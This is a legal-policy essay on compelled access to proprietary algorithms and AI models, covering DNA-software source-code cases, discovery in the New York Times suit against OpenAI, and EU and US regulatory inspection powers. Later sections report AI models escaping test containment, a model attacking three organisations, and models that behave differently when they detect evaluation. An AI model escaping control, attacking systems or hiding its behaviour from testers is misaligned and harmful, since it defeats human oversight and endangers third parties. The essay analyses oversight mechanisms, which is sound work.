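Adams found that FST dropped whole locations on the DNA from its calculation whenever certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. This happened without any notice to users, and the step did not appear in the publications about FST or in its validation records. According to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, this led FST to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The medical examiner's office phased the program out.

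This is strong evidence that documentation can leave out something important and that validation studies can miss it. The judges drew a similar lesson from a third program, STRmix, in which a coding error had affected 60 criminal cases. That example is weaker because, as the judges conceded, testing had first revealed the program's errors without anyone needing to read the code. Thirteen days after the decision, STRmix (2021) published a statement objecting that some of the briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. FST therefore supports the claim that an auditor may need to look inside a program, but STRmix is as good an argument for more testing from outside.

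### How often courts refused

Pickett's success was unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which someone contested access to TrueAllele's source code, and judges declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. Courts use different standards for admitting scientific evidence, and some of these standards explicitly include whether a method can be tested, but this seems to have made little difference. Nebraska's highest court applied one such standard in 2019 without requiring independent testing of the code.

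All three disclosure orders came relatively late, and in each case the defence could point to errors outsiders had found in similar software. The company's resistance also varied. According to Cybergenetics' list of rulings, nobody filed a motion to block the request in *Watson*, a Virginia case. In *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, the company told the judge it was unwilling to disclose the code, but attached terms for a protective order in case it had to.

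The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, later rejected another request for TrueAllele's code in a case described by National Law Review. The prosecution in that case had 42 validation studies, an estimated false-positive rate of 0.005%, and similar results from five unrelated programs. An independent program that gives the same answer is a better substitute for the code than a study by the developer, so this refusal is easier to defend than the earlier one in California. Courts have protected other developers too. In *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018), available on Justia, an appeal court directed a trial judge to deny a defendant both the code of STRmix and its developer's internal validation studies.

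The figure of 21 out of 24 is limited evidence about AI, because all 24 disputes concern one program from one company. The judges' reasoning also overlaps, because many of them relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that had accepted Perlin's evidence. The New Jersey judges called the resulting body of authority a "house of cards". The count also leaves out defendants who never asked for access, pleaded guilty first or reached a private agreement about it.

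*State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016) is often mentioned alongside these cases, but the court applied the constitutional right to due process, not a privilege test. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his scores from COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether an offender will commit further crimes. Loomis could see his answers and scores, but not how the program weighted the answers. The court thought this was enough. It required only that future reports warn judges about the tool's secrecy and other limitations, including that nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin.

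### Searching OpenAI's training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on its articles without permission. To prove this, the Times and other newspapers wanted to know which articles were in the training data. OpenAI declined to hand the data over but set up two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, where the newspapers' lawyers and experts could run their own searches. The participants called this the sandbox.

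The arrangement kept the data on OpenAI's systems, but the newspapers had to search it themselves. On 14 November 2024, after they had spent more than 150 hours on this, their programs and search results disappeared from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to trace where their articles had gone. The newspapers said OpenAI's engineers had erased the material. OpenAI blamed the way the sandbox had been handled, Cen and colleagues report.

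The newspapers then tried to shift the work to OpenAI by asking it to admit or deny a very long list of facts. OpenAI objected that this came to nearly 500 million separate requests. The two sides eventually compromised, agreeing that OpenAI would run the searches itself, using web addresses and six-word sequences that the newspapers supplied. Such a search finds exact copies well, but it can miss an article that was paraphrased or cut into short quotations and republished on another site without the original address.

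The sandbox resembles the controlled access that AI developers now offer auditors more closely than anything else in these cases. Its main weakness was that OpenAI controlled the machines where the other side stored its work. An auditor in the same position would want its own backups and an agreement on who repeats the work after a failure.

### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers also wanted logs of what ChatGPT had told its users. These could show how often the model reproduced articles and might support a claim that OpenAI had contributed to copying by its users. In November 2024, almost a year into the lawsuit, the newspapers learned that OpenAI had not been preserving all of these logs. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep the output it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and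 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new "AI privilege" for conversations with chatbots. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The two sides later agreed to end the general duty from 26 September, after which OpenAI had to keep preserving only logs linked to websites the newspapers had identified.

The next dispute was over a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that the sample left out business, education and API customers. OpenAI denied that most of the sample was relevant and offered instead to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works and produce only those.

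Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she reasoned that even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. Presumably they would help show what people use ChatGPT for. On privacy, the article says, she relied on three safeguards: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order already covered the evidence in the case. Her decision, quoted in LexisNexis' *OpenAI loses fight to keep ChatGPT logs secret in copyright case*, referred to "multiple layers of protection".

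Judge Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Can't Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026), he found that she had not ignored privacy or the possibility of a less burdensome method. A district judge reviewing this kind of order looks only for a clear error or a mistake of law, and the passage quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) uses that standard. He therefore did not have to decide whether he would have ordered the same thing.

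Two months later, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop the model reproducing protected text. The judge put off deciding whether to penalise the company.

The publishers did better than most of the criminal defendants partly because they had an easier test to meet. Federal judges ordinarily ask whether evidence is relevant and whether the burden of producing it is proportionate to the needs of the case, so the publishers did not have to prove that a fair decision was impossible without the chats. The main objection also concerned users' privacy, which removing names and reducing the sample can do a lot to protect, though neither step would do much to protect a model's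 weights.

### Other systems, and the missing order for weights

Cen and colleagues also reviewed other lawsuits over AI and older automated systems. They started from cases they knew, a casebook and news reports, then followed citations and searched legal databases. The collection helps show how disputes unfold, but it is not a random sample, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

| Case | What the requester wanted | Result |
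|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers and a program that scored their work | The scoring model and pupils' test results | An expert saw part of the code under a protective order but could not reproduce the scores |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong*, on disability budgets in Idaho | The formula, its weights and the data behind it | The judge ordered full disclosure |
| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, on an AI tool for care decisions | Design documents, source code, data and rules | The judge granted the documents and refused the code, data and rules |
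| *Kadrey v. Meta*, on books used to train Llama | Training data and records of how Meta got it | The judge ordered one set of later training data and refused the larger raw set as disproportionate |
| *Mobley v. Workday*, on AI that screens job applicants | Bias-test data and internal audits | The judge accepted that no test data existed; Workday claimed legal privilege for the audits |

None of the collected cases led to an order for the weights of a leading developer's model. In the suits against OpenAI and Meta, the recorded requests are for data, logs and internal records, which someone trying to prove that a company copied books has good reason to request first. The closest example is the Idaho case, in which the "weights" were the numbers in a fairly simple statistical formula that the state had built itself. An order against a leading developer could still exist, since many rulings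 on evidence are hard to find in court files. But there is no well-known precedent for how a court would set the terms of an opponent's access to such a model or assess the risk of theft.

In the Houston case, access to the code was not enough to check a teacher's score. The program scored each teacher by comparison with the others, so checking one score required the test results of pupils across the district and the state. The expert had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, but did not have that data. The judge left the trade secrets protected and let the teachers' claim of unfair process go ahead. The school district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that nobody could verify.

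### Proving a need for something unseen

Companies in these lawsuits tend to object both that the requester has not shown a need for the evidence and that, whatever the need, the evidence is secret, private or too expensive to produce. Together, these objections create the circular problem that Cen and colleagues call the privatization of proof.

In the Workday case, the plaintiffs asked for data used to test the hiring tool for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", and that no such data existed. The plaintiffs could hardly describe test results they had never seen, but they pointed to the company's fact sheet, which mentioned statistical tests for bias. The judge accepted Workday's answer. Workday also argued that its internal audits were confidential because its lawyers had directed them, and the judge asked for more argument on that point. AI developers could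 make the same argument about safety evaluations run through their legal departments.

Requesters have sometimes learned by luck what they needed to justify access. A link in a document they had received led the authors suing Meta to a database of internal approvals for training data, which Meta had not searched for evidence. Pickett's lawyers benefited from another defendant's success, since the FST code gave them a concrete reason to suspect errors in TrueAllele. Access to one system can therefore help justify access to another, but the first requester has to win an order without that help.

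A public body with its own powers may not have to rely on luck to get evidence. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan computer system issued fraud findings against unemployed people without any human review. The state's Auditor General later examined more than 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93% involved no actual fraud. No individual claimant could have done this, because it required the files of thousands of other people. The Auditor General's review is the best example in the collection of what a regulator can add to private lawsuits, and it required access to records of outcomes but not to the program's code.

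European data protection law offers another solution. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the customer asked how the check worked, Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula alone would not be enough.

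If a company believes that such an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The judges also held that national law may not, as a general rule, deny access whenever a trade secret is at risk.

The customer therefore does not have to prove what is in the material before a neutral person reads it. American judges can also inspect evidence privately, but in the tyre cases and in Chubbs the requester had to show necessity first. The European ruling entitles people subject to an automated decision to an explanation, not to a general inspection of the AI system, and an explanation may require much less than the code or weights. It also relies on someone independent of both sides to weigh their interests. If a regulator that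 wanted a developer's secrets for its own investigation also ruled on the request, it would receive them before anyone had decided whether it should have them.

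## Finding the legal power to demand access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand an AI developer's secrets and to rule on its own demand. No American authority has an equally broad power, although several can compel a company to produce documents. A regulator who wants to see model internals must therefore first find a law that covers the item, the developer and the model. Without one, the developer can refuse, whatever the regulator's reasons.

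A regulator in the European Union who wanted a model's activations to check for evaluation awareness would have a legal power that covers the request, at least for models already on the market. A regulator in the United States would probably need the developer's consent.

### Documents before the model

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which covers every leading language model. The Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, whose capabilities could cause large-scale damage, for example to public health or security. The Commission supervises both kinds of model through its AI Office.

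The European Commission's first power is to request information. According to the current text in its *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a developer for the documentation that the Act already requires the company to keep, or for any additional information needed to assess whether the company complies. The results of internal evaluations could fall into either category. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, but does not have to.

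"Necessary" is a much easier requirement to meet here than it was in the tyre cases. The Commission only has to name the duty it is checking and ask for something that helps to check it. For the standard documentation, the article does not mention necessity. The written standard is stricter for the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission. When the panel wants the Commission to request information for the panel's work, access must be "necessary and proportionate".

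The second power lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds:

1. to assess whether the developer complies with the Act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
2. to investigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union, "in particular" after the scientific panel has issued a formal warning

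On either ground, the Commission may request access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must state its purpose and reasons, and it may appoint outside experts to do the work. The AI Office may again hold a dialogue beforehand, this time about the developer's internal testing and safeguards.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes these powers as the first steps of an escalating sequence that can end with the Commission requiring changes to a model or ordering the company to withdraw it. This is a fair description for compliance checks, where a modest version of the exhaustion requirement applies. The Commission must find the documents inadequate before it asks for the model. It does not have to question former employees, search public sources or hire an expert to test the public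 version, though an American judge might expect this of a litigant.

### Whether the same order applies to systemic risk

The insufficiency condition appears only in the ground about compliance. If the drafters had wanted it to cover systemic risk too, they could have put it in the paragraph's opening words, which govern both grounds. Leaving it out of the systemic risk ground also makes practical sense, because a company's documents mostly describe what the company has noticed. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the developer could send honest, complete and reassuring test records that don't show how the model behaves outside tests.

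Christoph's summary of the article also links insufficiency to compliance and treats a warning from the panel as a separate trigger. Strictly, the warning is not required either, because "in particular" makes it only the main example.

A developer could argue that the condition still applies indirectly. EU institutions must act proportionately, which includes choosing a milder measure when it would work as well. A demand for weights would be hard to defend if nobody had yet asked the company for its own test results. The optional dialogue also suggests that lawmakers expected officials to talk to developers before asking for access.

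The better reading is probably that the Commission can investigate systemic risk without first establishing insufficiency, but would have to explain why it had skipped the easier step. The Court of Justice would ultimately decide this, and the power is only four months old.

The choice of ground matters because officials can often frame the same concern as a question of either compliance or systemic risk. For example, they can ask whether a company adequately assessed the risk that its model deceives people, which concerns compliance, or whether the model does deceive people, which concerns systemic risk. Choosing systemic risk lets them avoid the exhaustion step. That is sensible in an emergency, but at other times officials may do it merely for convenience.

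### What the Commission may ask to see

Article 92 does not mention weights. The details come from the Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 2 of this Regulation requires any decision demanding access to specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. Access may include:

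- use of an API, or internal access
- source code
- weights
- the infrastructure on which the model runs
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while someone interacts with the model

The list is open-ended and can extend to every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can therefore order a developer to give it the "employee-like access" that Anthropic gave METR by agreement.

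Inspecting the state of a running system appears to cover activations, although the Regulation does not use the word. The list does not include training data. Because the power is to access a model, the Commission would have a safer basis for requesting that data as information under Article 91.

CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reported in March that the draft already covered weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission kept both after a four-week public consultation. The Act itself gives access to the model, and the weights are most of what a model is. Access to weights therefore looks hard for a developer to challenge on the ground that an implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot create new powers.

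Two words in Article 2 limit the demand. The access must be "appropriate" to the objectives of the evaluation, and the developer must provide all the elements "necessary" to achieve them. "Appropriate" mainly means that the access must fit the evaluation's purpose. A demand for weights would be inappropriate if the evaluation only concerned whether the company had published a summary of its training data. But the word does not obviously require the Commission to choose the least intrusive access that would work. "Necessary" comes closer to requiring that, but it describes what the developer must deliver, so it sets a minimum. The company may not leave out anything the evaluation requires. A developer would naturally argue that the word also sets a maximum. That argument has some support in the Regulation's preamble, under which the Commission must specify its demands partly to keep them proportionate.

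Developers also may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. This rule addresses a problem that arose in the TrueAllele case in New Jersey, where the terms of access would have defeated its purpose. An AI developer could similarly give officials a connection too slow to run thousands of tests, so the Commission may set minimum requirements for speed and capacity in advance.

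The Commission may also require the developer to disable logging that could record how officials use the model, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the officials' questions might work out what they suspected, or train the next version to pass. But logs also help developers detect theft, and someone who copied the model's weights during an unlogged session would leave fewer traces. This power therefore makes the security of the Commission's own evaluators more important.

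Article 2 contains no step for weighing the Commission's need against the harm to the developer, although the drafters included such a test elsewhere in the same Regulation. When a company accused of breaking the Act asks to read the Commission's file, the Commission may, in exceptional cases, withhold a document if the harm to whoever supplied it would outweigh the document's importance for the defence.

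A regulator also needs available staff to use a legal right to inspect a running model. The title of an Agence Europe report by Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, refers to the number who work on AI safety. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

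### National authorities and source code

The closest thing in the EU AI Act to an American privilege test applies to high-risk AI systems. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in each EU country, will supervise many of these systems, including those used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

As the European Commission's *Article 74* sets out, these authorities get full access to a system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it, where this is relevant and limited to what they need for their tasks. Paragraph 13 is stricter about source code. An authority must make a reasoned request, and it gets the code only if both of these conditions hold:

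1. The code is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
2. The authority has exhausted tests, audits and checks based on the developer's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

The second condition requires a narrower search than the one Yanping Chen had to make for her leaker. The authority only has to work through what the developer provides, and it can stop when that material proves insufficient. But it does have to do some checking, and an expert's prediction that the documents would not help should not be enough.

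In December 2026 an authority would have almost nothing to use this power on. Article 74 has applied since 2 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 74*, but in July the EU postponed the requirements that an authority would be checking. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Until the requirements apply, an authority can't show that it needs source code to check compliance with them.

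A national authority may also need information about the general-purpose model underneath a product, which another company built. Before the 2026 amendments, Article 75(3), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, let an authority that had made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office then had 30 days to pass on whatever it considered relevant. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments give supervision to the AI Office alone when one company makes both the model and the product.

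A national official must exhaust the alternatives before seeing the code of a program that sorts job applications. The Commission, if it is investigating systemic risk, can ask for the weights of a leading model without a written duty to exhaust the alternatives first. This is somewhat lopsided, because losing the weights would be far more damaging than losing the code. Lawmakers may have trusted one central office more than dozens of national ones, or thought that larger dangers justified a faster route.

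### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has so far used the milder of its powers. In July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic later reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as reported in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

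The requests seem to go beyond the two incidents. Constantin writes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records that the panel met that day specifically to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

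Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. The Commission reportedly wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected EU-based organisations.

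On that account, the Commission has not yet demanded access to either company's models in these inquiries. If it finds the replies inadequate, it will have met the condition for a compliance evaluation. Its earlier view that the voluntary documents were inadequate would not have been enough, because the condition refers to information gathered under Article 91. The implementing Regulation also allows the Commission to use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so it can request access to a model without first accusing anyone, whereas a litigant needs a claim before asking for evidence.

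### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The larger uncertainty is whether the Act applies to these incidents at all, because it contains several exclusions for research. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Another provision, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act also excludes research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market or into service, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

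Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exclusions settle the matter. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He thinks it is a stretch to say that somebody has put an agent into service when it escapes from a test.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation. The Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

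The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power better than where the power comes from. The exclusions all still apply after a model causes harm outside the laboratory. The exception for real-world testing does not help much, because it is meant for tests that a company chooses to run outside a laboratory, and nobody planned these break-ins as a product test.

On Scannell's reading, however, a company could keep its most capable model in-house for years, use it heavily and never come under the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models used only internally may still fall under the Act. This matters in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, takes a middle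 position, arguing that the Act required developers to report this incident but might not require them to report future ones.

The Commission could avoid part of the dispute. Both companies also sell models in the EU and must assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful ones. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would support requests for records of how a company contains and tests its models. It would give much weaker support to a demand for the weights of an unreleased research model, the kind an investigator of these incidents would most want to examine.

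### State laws in the United States

California and New York require developers to report but do not let officials inspect a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of their risk assessments for internal model use.

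These summaries give the state a limited view of internal evaluations, and officials do not have to show a need for them. But the developer chooses what goes into a summary and makes the initial decision about what counts as a trade secret. It may remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, as long as it explains the redactions and keeps the full versions for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act requires similar published frameworks, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

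Neither statute entitles officials to query an unreleased model or to see model weights. If a state's attorney general sued a developer for breaking one of these laws, the state could ask for more evidence in discovery, but it would face the same court tests as any other litigant.

Under the Illinois audit requirement, an auditor's access may depend on what the auditor needs to reach an opinion and on whether the developer can replace an auditor who asks for too much.

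### Federal measures

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is the federal measure that comes closest to inspecting models before release. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before its release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that an executive order cannot create mandatory rules unless Congress has already granted the power to do so, and this one disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

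The government does have other ways to pressure a company. In the summer of 2026 an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks. De Mooy thinks developers have probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. An export control order can stop a company from supplying a model, but it does not entitle officials to inspect the model's internals. Still, the threat of an order may persuade a company to grant access that no statute lets the government demand.

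For a developer, this informal arrangement could be worse than a compulsory one. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy objects that companies cannot predict which models the government will want to review, and cannot properly challenge a decision they do not understand. She wants the government to publish its criteria, explain its decisions in writing and let developers appeal to another authority. The Commission has much broader powers on paper, but it must state the legal basis and reasons for each demand.

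Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have committed to hiring outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in early December. These commitments are voluntary, so an auditor's access will also depend on its contract with the company. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

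Federal agencies can compel documents under older laws. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, asking for documents about safety incidents. A civil investigative demand works much like a subpoena. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw it, and if the company still refuses, the FTC has to go to a federal court. The power to issue these demands is probably the most useful existing federal power for getting internal evaluations, but it was not designed for testing models.

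The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would change this. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced model unless they took part. On request, they would have to provide what the programme needed, which could include source code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the model. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. De Mooy mentions a rival proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would require independent audits and security testing.

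### What each power requires

No power in the table requires all four elements of the court tests. The entries are based on the written rules, but a court reviewing a demand may add something close to balancing when it applies general principles, such as proportionality in the EU or the American rule against unduly burdensome demands.

| Power | Is access compelled? | Relevance | Necessity | Exhaustion | Balancing |
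|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91: standard documentation | Yes | Yes, through the stated purpose | No | No | No |
| Article 91: additional information | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Article 92: evaluation for compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: information under Article 91 must be insufficient | No |
| Article 92: evaluation for systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Article 74(12): documentation and data of high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
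| Article 74(13): source code of high-risk systems | Yes, but with little to apply to before December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes, or the other checks must prove insufficient | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Reports only; the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Fixed in advance by statute | No | No | No |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Yes, for documents and information | Yes | No | No | Only as a limit on undue burden |
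| Executive Order 14409 | No | Criteria secret | Criteria secret | Criteria secret | Criteria secret |
| White House accord | No | Left to contracts | Left to contracts | Left to contracts | Left to contracts |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | It would be | Yes | Yes, for the testing programme | No | No |

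## Setting how much the authority must show

American judges make litigants prove that they need a trade secret, but they usually ask much less of government agencies. An agency that demands documents must show that it has the power to demand them and that they are relevant. Congress has sometimes required more of agencies, including once for source code. Anyone designing a rule for AI therefore has to decide whether regulators should have to prove need at all.

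### Agencies that may go fishing

The usual standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered twenty salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices. The companies reported that they had complied, and little happened for about four years. In 1947, the FTC demanded much more detailed reports, including every producer's prices and terms of sale since January 1944. It had no evidence that anyone had resumed the old practices. Two companies refused and called the demand a fishing expedition.

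The Court assumed that it was one and ruled for the FTC anyway. Judges can't go fishing, it reasoned, because their job is to decide disputes, so they must know how evidence bears on a dispute before they summon it. An agency that enforces a law is more like a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects an offence "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not" happening. The agency's demand is lawful if it meets three conditions:

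1. The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
2. The demand is not too indefinite.
3. The information is reasonably relevant.

The FTC did not have to show that it needed the reports, had looked elsewhere or had weighed the harm to the companies. The justices noted that it might well have had to present some evidence of a violation if it had asked a court to order the reports.

The Court did set limits: when one company warned that the FTC might next require carmakers to file reports that included actual cars, the justices replied that the power would stop well short of that. An AI developer could use this argument too, since a power to demand reports about a model does not obviously extend to the model itself. But a company has to ask the agency to narrow its demand before complaining to a judge, and neither salt producer had asked.

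Forty years later, a university asked the Supreme Court for almost exactly the test that AI developers might want. After the University of Pennsylvania denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, a professor in its business school, she filed a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The EEOC demanded her tenure file and the files of five men who she said had been treated better. The university withheld the confidential reviews by other academics and argued that a judge should have to find a particular need for them before ordering their disclosure.

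In the U.S. Supreme Court's *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), all nine justices refused to make the EEOC show a specific need for a university's peer reviews. Congress had given the EEOC a right to relevant evidence with no exception for these reviews, and it could change the statute if it disliked the result. The Court also reasoned that a test of need would produce a lot of litigation and help employers who wanted to delay an investigation. It thought any proof of discrimination was probably in the files the university wanted to protect.

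This case is the closest American precedent for a dispute between a regulator and an AI developer, and it suggests that judges won't add a test of need to a statute that requires only relevance. However, the EEOC could investigate only after someone had sworn a charge of discrimination, which limited where it could look. The Court also stressed that peer reviews had no history of legal protection, whereas trade secrets have a long one. A leaked tenure review also does far less damage than a stolen model.

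Bank examiners have more freedom than the EEOC because they do not need a complaint or even a subpoena. Federal law lets them examine all the affairs of a national bank, and they do so on a regular schedule. A bank can't withhold a loan file by arguing that the examiner doesn't need it.

Banking law protects secrecy mainly after the examiner has seen the records. The examiners' reports and ratings are "confidential supervisory information", which even the bank may not publish without permission. A bank that shows its lawyers' advice to an examiner can still withhold that advice from everyone else. If shareholders sue the bank and ask for the examiners' opinions, judges apply a qualified privilege, weighing the shareholders' need against the harm to frank supervision. The test of need therefore applies to outsiders who want the regulator's files, not to the regulator, which has free access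 to the bank.

This would suit most of a developer's documents, but it is harder to extend to weights. A bank's loan files are of limited use to a thief, unlike model weights. Banks also accept examination in return for a charter and deposit insurance, while AI developers in the United States have made no similar agreement.

### Two rules that require a reason

Congress did impose something close to a privilege test on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. Since 1998 the IRS has generally been unable to demand the source code of accounting and tax software. As the U.S. Code's *Special procedures for summonses for computer software* (2020) sets out, it can do so only if:

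1. it cannot otherwise reasonably check an item on a tax return, either from the taxpayer's records or by running the program
2. it identifies with reasonable specificity the part of the code it needs
3. it determines that its need outweighs the risk of unauthorised disclosure of trade secrets

These conditions cover necessity, exhaustion and balancing, and the section was still in the U.S. Code in November 2026. They also distinguish running a program from reading its code, much as an AI regulator might distinguish querying a model from inspecting its internals. The IRS does the balancing itself, but if it goes to court to enforce a demand, either side can ask for a hearing on whether the IRS has met the conditions.

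Congress also anticipated that a company might keep the IRS from meeting the test by withholding a working copy of the program. If the IRS cannot check an item without running the program, it formally asks the taxpayer and the software's owner for a working copy. If they don't supply one within 180 days, the law treats the first two conditions as met. A developer could not then defeat a request for source code by refusing to provide a working copy that might have made the code unnecessary.

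The test does not apply to investigations of tax offences, or to software that a taxpayer developed mainly for its own use. The second exception would be a bad one to copy for AI, because it would give the least protection to unreleased research models, which may be a developer's most valuable models.

The other example is the hazard communication standard of the United States Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which requires manufacturers to tell workers about hazardous substances but lets them keep the exact identity of an ingredient secret. In an emergency, the manufacturer must give the identity at once to the doctor or nurse treating the patient. It can ask for a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement "as soon as circumstances permit", as OSHAcademy quotes the rule.

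When there is no emergency, the requester must submit a written request that describes at least one of seven occupational health needs and explains in detail why the chemical's identity is necessary, according to LSU Law's *Trade Secrets*. The request must also explain why other information, such as the chemical's properties or ways to limit exposure, would not be enough. The requester must also sign a confidentiality agreement. A toxicologist can meet this seemingly strict test without knowing what the ingredient is, because every part of the explanation concerns the toxicologist's own work.

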